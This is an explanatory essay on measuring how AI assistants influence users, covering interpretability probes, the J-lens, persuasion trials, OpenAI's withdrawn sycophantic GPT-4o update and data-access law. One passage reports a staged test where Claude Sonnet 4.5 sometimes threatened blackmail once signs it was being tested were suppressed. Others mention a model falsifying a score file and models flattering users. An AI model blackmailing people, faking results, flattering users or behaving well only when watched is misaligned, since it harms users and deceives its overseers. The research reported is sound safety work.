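The dashboard experiment explains differences in what a model writes. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) tried to get closer to the effect on the reader. They trained probes on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to estimate after each turn whether someone was being persuaded, that person's personality type, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. About 100 invented conversations per category were enough to train the probes.

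They tested the probes on real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. The persuasion probe was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate. In invented conversations between AI agents, it was most accurate in the last turn or two, because the agents tended to hold out until the end. In one real conversation, the probe's estimate of persuasion dropped sharply when the person refused, then rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes, apparently because the probe registered politeness as agreement.

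These results support opening the model less than they may seem to. The model with the probes took no part in the conversations, and in the charity data both speakers were human. The probes therefore show what a model can detect in a transcript, not what made the persuader effective. Asking the same small model whether the person had been persuaded worked best at roughly the same turns as the probes did. The probes were much faster, which would matter when analyzing millions of conversations, and came closer to a stronger model's labels for the type of appeal. But those labels are uncertain, because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on them only modestly, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

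Other researchers look for the model's own tendencies. In 2025, a group introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. They found each vector by subtracting the average activations in replies without the trait from the average in replies with it. Researchers can add the vector to the activations to strengthen the trait, or measure how far the activations already point in that direction.

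Their measurements depend on how they define the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which builds on this method, defines sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. This definition doesn't mention accuracy, so the direction may not separate deserved praise from flattery. The paper also has a "passionate" persona, which uses enthusiastic language to inspire people to act. The warm reply to the nurse might match either. Templeton and colleagues caution more generally that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

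### Words a model is ready to say

Probes and persona vectors find only properties that researchers have already thought of. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (July 2026) described the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that produces a list of words without researchers first choosing what to look for. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

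The lens measures which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier activation shifts the later one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

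The researchers tested whether these words affect the model's answers by swapping them. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared near the top of its readout, and it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

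They then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So a small part of the model's activity, which the researchers call the J-space, seems to control most of what the model can report.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and came across material it could use to blackmail an executive. It never did. But the readout included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed the directions for these words, along with related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended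 partly on signs that the scenario was a test. If the same happened with advice, a company could test its assistant for flattery, find none, and release a model that flatters ordinary users. Nobody has shown this for advice, and suppressing several directions at once may have had other effects. Still, this seems to be the best evidence so far that outside tests can mislead.

The lens also picks up the model's reactions to users. When someone mentioned a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realise the danger, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the finished model's readout while it was still processing the message. Before the model was trained as an assistant, these words appeared only once it began its reply, and the readout during the message seemed to describe the user instead. An engineer studying the nurse's conversation could look for similar words, then suppress them to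 see whether the advice changed.

She might not find any. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Its practised skills don't seem to pass through the J-space. The model could also classify the sentiment of a text almost normally when the researchers heavily suppressed the J-space. A model might therefore detect the nurse's enthusiasm and match it without any telling word appearing in the readout.

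The words that do appear can be ambiguous. When one model falsified a score file, its readout included "manipulation". This probably referred to the data, but in a conversation with the nurse the same word might refer to her. The lens also covers only words that are single tokens, and the J-space is small. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Several directions may represent one idea, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene puts the number of distinct concepts nearer six, according to the blogger thezvi in *No Space Like J-Space*. The estimate comes from a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The two wrote it while in discussion with the Anthropic team, which was still changing its report partly in response to their questions, so the commentary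 is not a fully independent check.

Readings like these may also become unreliable if developers train against them. Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam, because a model trained to produce good readings might learn only to do that. The July paper shows that training can also change the J-space indirectly. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever they interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its readout even without an interruption, and its behaviour improved. Suppressing those words removed most of the improvement, so in this case they did affect the behaviour. An auditor who found "honest" in the readout from the nurse's conversation would want to run the same check before concluding that the word had affected the model's replies.

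### One state, many readers

Suppose Amodei's brain scan worked perfectly, and showed that the assistant praised the move because the nurse sounded keen. It would still not show whether the praise changed her mind. Influence is a relation between a reply and a reader. If $Y_i(a)$ is how strongly person $i$ favours moving after reply $a$, and $Y_i(b)$ is how strongly the same person would have favoured it after reply $b$, the influence of getting $a$ instead of $b$ is

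$$Y_i(a) - Y_i(b)$$

On a scale from 0 to 10, the nurse might be at 7 after a warm reply and 5 after a neutral one, an influence of 2 points. A colleague who had already signed her contract might be at 9 either way. If both typed the same message, the model could be in the same state and send them the same reply. Opening the model can help explain why it produced $a$ rather than $b$, but both values of $Y$ are facts about the reader.

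Psychologists have long made a similar point about persuasion between people. Jaipersaud and colleagues cite some theories that attribute persuasion mainly to the person who receives the message, and others that stress the sender or the message itself. Their own results are consistent with the recipient playing a role. Low scores for agreeableness or high scores for neuroticism in the first few turns predicted many of the refusals to donate. The opposite scores did not predict who would give, and some people with low agreeableness gave anyway.

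Examining the model's guesses about its users would not reliably get around this, because those guesses are often wrong, as the man with the dresses found. The personality probes also gave mixed results, and no method was best for every trait. Even a correct guess that a user is anxious or well educated would not show what she would have decided after a different reply.

People who want to open the model can reply that they always intended to run experiments on people too. Internal readings explain where an influence comes from, and experimenters can use them to decide what to test. Following the Hawaii result, researchers could randomly assign people to a model with the status guess set high or low, ask everyone to plan the same trip, and compare what they come to believe about flights and what they book. The trial of relationship-seeking AI already used this kind of design, with a steering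 vector set to five different strengths. Finding an internal cause can also help researchers look for its effects on other topics. If a low status guess shortens holidays, it might also make career advice less ambitious, and researchers who saw only a conversation about the Maldives would be unlikely to check for that.

This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the claim that influence *cannot* be traced without looking inside the model. Researchers could run much the same trial by changing only what the user types about her income. They would lose some precision, since any change in wording may affect the model's answer in other ways, but that may be acceptable where people already suspect a cause. Users only had to read the model's answers to notice the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The need to look inside is greater when nobody suspects the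 cause, or when the model behaves differently in tests.

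## The view that influence can be measured without opening the model

Some researchers would study AI the way medicine studies a drug whose mechanism is unknown. They would run trials of the nurse's assistant to find out what it does to people. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady people's moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. We know what both drugs do because researchers can give a drug to some patients, withhold it from others and compare the groups.

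### Testing without a mechanism

The history of medicine also gives them a reason to distrust explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group.

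An engineer who blames a flattery feature for the nurse's decision is in a similar position to those surgeons until she runs a trial. The trial would detect an effect even if her theory were wrong.

In medicine, the argument is usually about relying on an AI system's diagnoses, which puts the system in the role of a doctor. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against letting black-box systems act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The comparison with aspirin is more direct when tracing influence, because the system is then in the role of the drug.

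Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, propose a research field along these lines, modelled on the study of animals. They want it to centre on randomised experiments and other methods from the behavioural sciences, and point out that the people who build AI systems are rarely trained in them. They also doubt that publishing the code would be enough, since even someone who has the code may be unable to predict what a system will do once it interacts with people and other systems.

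But they still see a need for research on mechanisms. They borrow four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked what mechanism produces an animal's behaviour, how the individual develops it, what function it serves and how it evolved. They think a full account needs all four answers, and that answering the question about mechanism will require more work on interpretability. Their position is compatible with opening the model, as long as this isn't required for measuring its effects.

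The comparison with drugs is weak because aspirin stays the same, while developers keep changing their models and people use a chatbot for far more purposes than any drug. *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, an article in the magazine Nautilus, suggests that the number of AI systems is growing faster than the number of studies of their behaviour. A trial of last year's assistant on career questions may therefore be a poor guide to how this year's assistant influences people who ask about divorce.

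### Opaque experts

Human advisers are opaque too. If the nurse had gone to a careers counsellor, she could not have inspected the counsellor's brain, and the counsellor might have unknowingly made up reasons for the advice after giving it.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a double standard to demand more transparency from AI than from people. Ross (2022) describes the two main positions in *AI and the expert*. Zerilli and colleagues argue that many proposed rules would hold AI to a higher standard than people, and higher than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard but think the stricter standard for AI is appropriate.

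Ross thinks both sides should compare AI systems with experts rather than with ordinary people. We expect ordinary people, but not experts, to give reasons that most others can follow. People evacuate because of hurricane forecasts they can't check, and a patient would need something like medical training to follow all of a doctor's reasoning. Ross sees transparency mainly as a way to establish whether a system deserves trust, and argues that opaque AI may be acceptable where people can establish this by other means.

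One reply, which Ross attributes to Robbins, is that some decisions must not rest on inappropriate considerations, and an opaque system may use them without anyone knowing. Deleting race from a lender's data doesn't solve this, because a system could combine postcode and university to much the same effect. Advice might go wrong in the same way. When researchers set the user's status to low, a chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

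Human experts also differ from large models in opacity and reach. A second doctor can usually follow and challenge the first doctor's reasoning, while a large model is partly opaque even to its developer. A biased counsellor might advise a few hundred people a year, but a biased model can give the same slanted advice to millions.

These are good reasons to demand more of AI before relying on it, but they don't prevent anyone from measuring its influence. Political scientists have measured how far canvassers change people's minds without knowing what the canvassers were thinking.

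### What random assignment shows

Nobody can observe $Y_i(a) - Y_i(b)$, the influence on one nurse of a warm reply instead of a neutral one, but a trial can estimate its average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(a) - Y_i(b)] = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(a)] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i(b)]$$

The right-hand side contains two separate averages, so researchers can estimate them from different people. If they toss a coin to decide which reply each nurse gets, the two groups will differ only by chance in how keen they already were, how much they earn and how close they live to their parents. The warm group's average score then estimates the average if everyone had received the warm reply. This calculation doesn't use the model's weights or features, and it would work just as well if a person had written the replies.

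The calculation also leaves out which nurses changed. Suppose four nurses would give these scores out of 10:

| Nurse | After a neutral reply | After a warm reply, case 1 | After a warm reply, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Beth | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Carol | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Dee | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In case 1, the warm reply moves everyone by 1 point. In case 2, it moves only Ana, by 4 points. The scores after a warm reply are 4, 5, 6 and 7 in both cases, so a trial that recorded only these scores could not distinguish the cases, however many nurses like these took part.

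Asking for a score beforehand helps, but does not show what caused a change. If Ana went from 3 to 7, the reply might have caused the change, or she might have realised how much she wanted the job while writing her message. The average effect across users is enough for a company deciding whether to release a model, but Ana cannot learn from it whether her own score would have risen anyway.

### Sample size

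Small effects require large trials. If each group has $n$ people and scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 take it to the threshold for significance, where half of all trials would detect it, and another 0.84 raise that share to 80%. If $d$ is the effect divided by $\sigma$, the number of people needed in each group is

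$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The middle column below assumes a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Standardised effect | Effect in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | about 1,570 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | about 39,200 |

Detecting an effect one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many people. Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's earlier scores. If the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and the last figure falls to about 14,000.

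Effects on a minority are much harder to find. Suppose an assistant shifts only recently bereaved users, who make up one user in 50, by half a standard deviation. The average effect is then 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group. A trial of bereaved people alone would need 63 per group, but the researchers would first have to suspect that bereavement mattered. Looking inside the model could save them a lot of work if it showed that the model treated bereaved users differently.

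### Experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, show how much researchers can learn from outside. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, and compared the effects:

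| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant |
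| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each person had one of the smallest effects, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size but differed in their later training, so the gap between them also shows how quickly a trial of a named model can go out of date.

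The model tended to be more persuasive in conditions where it made many checkable claims, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions. The claims in these conditions were often less accurate. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also told one model to use made-up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product.

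Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely mechanism without examining the model's activations, but this mechanism is in the text. They also randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may change a reply in other ways.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested this explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On political issues, AI moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. After another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

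The researchers then made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is much better evidence that the amount of information matters, although slowing the AI down also gave people more time to think of objections.

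The experiment doesn't show why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader, or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. These explanations are about readers, so opening the model would not show which is right.

The advantage extended to behaviour in a separate experiment, in which AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did. But the political effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

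These studies do not show how much ordinary assistants influence people. The models had instructions to persuade, the participants were paid to take part, and the political experiments measured attitudes to particular policies, not value priorities. An assistant that nobody has told to favour Bristol might have a smaller effect on the nurse, or a larger one if she trusts it more. Finding out would require a different trial using the same kind of method.

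### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

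OpenAI had tested the model before release. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

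Users' approval was a poor test of this update because OpenAI had also used it in training, by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users noticed the fault by reading the model's answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night and started the full withdrawal on Monday.

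This is a useful example for people who want to open the model, because a comparison among real users had favoured a faulty product. Random assignment can make two groups comparable, but researchers still have to decide what to measure. If they measure only whether people like the answers, flattery may look like an improvement.

It is less clear that looking inside the model would have prevented the mistake. Researchers had already found a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, and monitoring a similar feature in GPT-4o might have revealed the problem. But anyone who had thought to monitor it could have written an ordinary test for sycophancy instead. OpenAI responded by adding such tests and giving more weight to its testers' impressions.

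The case is also weaker support for outside testing than the quick withdrawal might suggest, because the flattery was obvious. An update that made people very slightly more likely to act on impulse might have produced no complaints. OpenAI's account covers what the model wrote and how users rated it, but includes no measurement of whether the model changed what users believed or did.

OpenAI could have measured this by asking people in both arms of its A/B test about their decisions. Even to detect an effect of 0.02, it would have needed only about 78,400 of its 500 million weekly users. Outside researchers would have to recruit that many people themselves. At £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid, 15-minute sessions would cost about £235,000 in participant payments alone. The researchers would still be studying paid volunteers instead of people using ChatGPT in their own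 lives.

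## The view that the main barrier is withheld data

OpenAI could run such a trial cheaply because it already has the users and records of what they asked and what the model replied. Some critics of the technology industry think outsiders could already know far more about how AI influences people, and that the main obstacle is that companies choose not to share such data.

The law professor Frank Pasquale made the general case in his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*. He uses "black box" to mean both a system whose workings are secret and a recording device like the one in an aeroplane. Large internet companies operate both kinds, recording people in great detail while revealing little about themselves, which Pasquale compares to a one-way mirror. Burrell called this kind of opacity secrecy, and a change in the law could remove much of it without any progress in interpretability.

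### Opacity as a choice

In *Black-Boxed Politics*, an essay for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) argue that people call systems "black boxes" too readily. Several systems that caused scandals were simple statistical models that a trained person could have read. Others are closed for reasons unrelated to their complexity. The European Union (EU) funded iBorderCtrl, a project to build an AI lie detector for its borders, and a member of the European Parliament asked to see the project's ethics assessment. The authorities refused because they considered it commercial information, although reading it would not have required understanding a neural network.

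When a model really is complex, Foryciarz and colleagues want companies to disclose the human decisions behind it, such as what the system should optimise, what data it learns from and which errors its makers will accept. They cite a system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It favoured healthier White patients over Black patients with greater medical need, because its designers had treated high costs as a sign of high need, and American hospitals spend less on Black patients. That one decision explains the bias better than a list of the model's parameters would. Similarly, the public learned about the role of thumbs-up ratings in training the withdrawn GPT-4o update only after the update had gone wrong.

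In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone describes a tool that predicted how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company described the tool as support for its staff, but journalists who investigated the company found that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions.

In these examples, an organisation made a decision about someone. An AI assistant's influence is harder to document because the person makes the decision herself. The nurse could learn from a description of the assistant's design what its developers were trying to achieve, but not how it affected her.

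### The records that companies hold

For that, researchers would need records of her use. Four kinds would help:

- **Exposure logs** would show exactly what she read, and when.
- **Version records** would show which model and which written instructions produced each reply.
- **Internal trials** would show how randomly chosen groups of users behaved with different versions.
- **Histories of use** would show what she asked over several months, including about other subjects.

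The last of these could help most with the persistence link. If the nurse began to put pay before family after the conversation about Bristol, her later questions about holidays or housing might show it. Anthropic has studied its own users' conversations, but outside researchers can't do the same without the company's help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* says private companies have a near-monopoly on critical information about AI's effects and few duties to release it.

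Social media companies hold similar records, and researchers have had access to some of them. More than five years after the 2020 US elections, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* that networks of accounts with false identities had reached at least 37 million Facebook users during the elections, or 15% of the platform's active American adults.

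In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) used records covering all active American adults on the two platforms. They counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly caught it posting falsehoods. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu summarises their results in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. Among the most exposed 2.5% of users, such content made up about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. A survey would probably have missed this pattern, since few people know how fact-checkers have rated the pages they follow.

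### Experiments with Meta's help

Research on feeds also allows a comparison between studies done with a company's help and studies done without it. In 2020, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved randomly chosen volunteers from the usual algorithm-ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, they had spent much less time on the platforms and had seen more political and untrustworthy content. The researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in how polarised they were.

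Other experiments in the project had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes one that removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. It included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists two more. According to their titles, the study of reshared posts found no change in opinions, and the study of like-minded sources found no polarising effect.

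The ranking experiment was later disputed. While it was running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that these changes altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment, and that the published study did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%.

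A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so it was 0.591 times as large. Suppose the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the whole study and left the chronological feed alone. Without them, the share would have been

$$\frac{0.591}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.78$$

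times as large, a difference of only 22%. The ordinary algorithm's true advantage was probably somewhere between 22% and 41%, because the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, when the experiment was almost half over. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so even this range is uncertain.

The dispute is about what people saw, and Bagchi and colleagues offer no evidence that Facebook's ordinary feed changes anyone's politics. But the finding of no effect on attitudes also comes from an unusual few months. Meta had no duty to declare changes to its algorithm, although the researchers had declared their plans in advance, as good practice requires. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that most details of the changes are still not public and that Meta has cited the project's studies in support of its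 platforms. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, reports that Meta funded the 2023 study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though Meta says it had no right to approve the paper before publication.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues had the same difficulty. For three months, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed, including belief in false claims. Rizoiu calls the study good science but warns against reading too much into it. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, from a feed that Meta had already cleaned up. It also left in misleading posts from sources that fact-checkers had not identified. Researchers have estimated that unflagged misleading material about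 COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the material that fact-checkers flagged.

The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for future research. David Lazer, who worked on the Meta studies, writes in *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* that Meta has not invited further independent research on its later changes to moderation. Researchers also cannot simply repeat the experiment on untrustworthy sources in the United States, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

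### Experiments without the platform's help

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided the need for permission by writing a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed on X, sent it to their own server, and reordered it before the participant saw it. They had described the experiment a year earlier in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

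A language model on the server checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. If a post expressed at least four of them, the extension could move it far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts. The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to their feeds for the first three.

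Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both intervals come close to zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so this comparison may make a week on X seem more powerful than it is. Effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by the final survey.

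Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, needed even less technology. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed and one that X's algorithm selected and ranked, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore measure what happened when people switched the algorithm on as well as when they switched it off:

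| Outcome | Change after switching on | Change after switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are in percentage points, and none in the last column is statistically significant. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their hostility towards the other party. The outcomes that changed were attitudes to policies and current events. Someone who comes to rank immigration above health care as a political issue may still care about the same things in her own life.

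The difference between the two columns may help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect. Their experiment only switched the algorithm off. On X, people who switched it on began following conservative activists it had promoted, and would have kept seeing those accounts in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. Turning an algorithm off after several years may not undo much if it has already changed whom someone follows.

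This explanation is persuasive but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed might have reacted differently for reasons the researchers didn't measure, and Facebook in 2020 was a different platform from X in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge the limitations of working independently of X. For most participants, they had to rely on self-reports of feed use, and 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed. The sample was too small to study subgroups reliably, and X could have made unannounced changes to its algorithm during the study.

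Company records did not settle the question in 2020, and researchers got a useful answer without them in 2023. But both independent methods depended on features of X. An extension can reorder posts because the platform has already supplied them, and Gauthier and colleagues needed X to offer two feeds. A chatbot, however, usually gives a single answer written for one person. Researchers can build their own chatbot from a company's model and invite people to use it, as in the UK advice trial, but they then learn only about conversations they arranged.

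### What the law requires

Bagchi and colleagues hoped that the EU's Digital Services Act, if properly enforced, would let researchers study platforms without an invitation. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require the company to give them data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must also concern a "systemic risk", such as a threat to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

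The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Their examples of data that researchers may request include individual exposure histories and A/B test results, which cover much of what critics say companies withhold. But a chatbot falls under Article 40 only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine. The right to data also doesn't let researchers assign users to groups, so they could not make a company run a new trial.

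The EU's AI Act deals with influence more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned certain manipulative AI systems. To establish a breach, someone would have to show that:

1. the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. the aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. this caused them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
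4. the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The third condition depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for one person. The nurse in Leeds could not rely on the Act, because the UK has left the EU. But if a nurse in Cork had taken a job in Dublin after a similar conversation, her lawyer would struggle to prove, even with a complete log, that she would otherwise have stayed in Cork. The ban also covers effects on groups, so a randomised trial could provide evidence, and the company is often best placed to run one. It is unclear whether flattery that emerged by accident in training would count as purposefully manipulative. A slow change in someone's values would fall outside the ban unless it led to a harmful decision.

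Two other parts of the Act are less relevant to the nurse in Cork than they sound. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but she already knew that. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make certain decisions that significantly affect them. Once the Act's rules for such systems apply, she could use this right if the hospital in Dublin rejected her with the help of recruitment software, but not to learn how an assistant influenced her own decision to apply.

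### Privacy, trade secrets and the limits of logs

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. The nurse's history might include her salary, her parents' health and her doubts about her marriage, and removing her name would not make it anonymous. Privacy is a strong objection to publishing chat logs, but a weaker objection to all research on them. Bagchi and colleagues used counts of how often people viewed news links, which were enough to show a change in the feed, but not in anyone's beliefs.

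Researchers can also ask users to donate their records. Gauthier and colleagues' browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each feed to the participant's computer, and the participant then uploaded the file. Only 599 people, or 12% of the final sample, ran the extension at the end of the study. The share might be even lower for chat histories, and the people with the most sensitive conversations would probably be the least willing to donate them.

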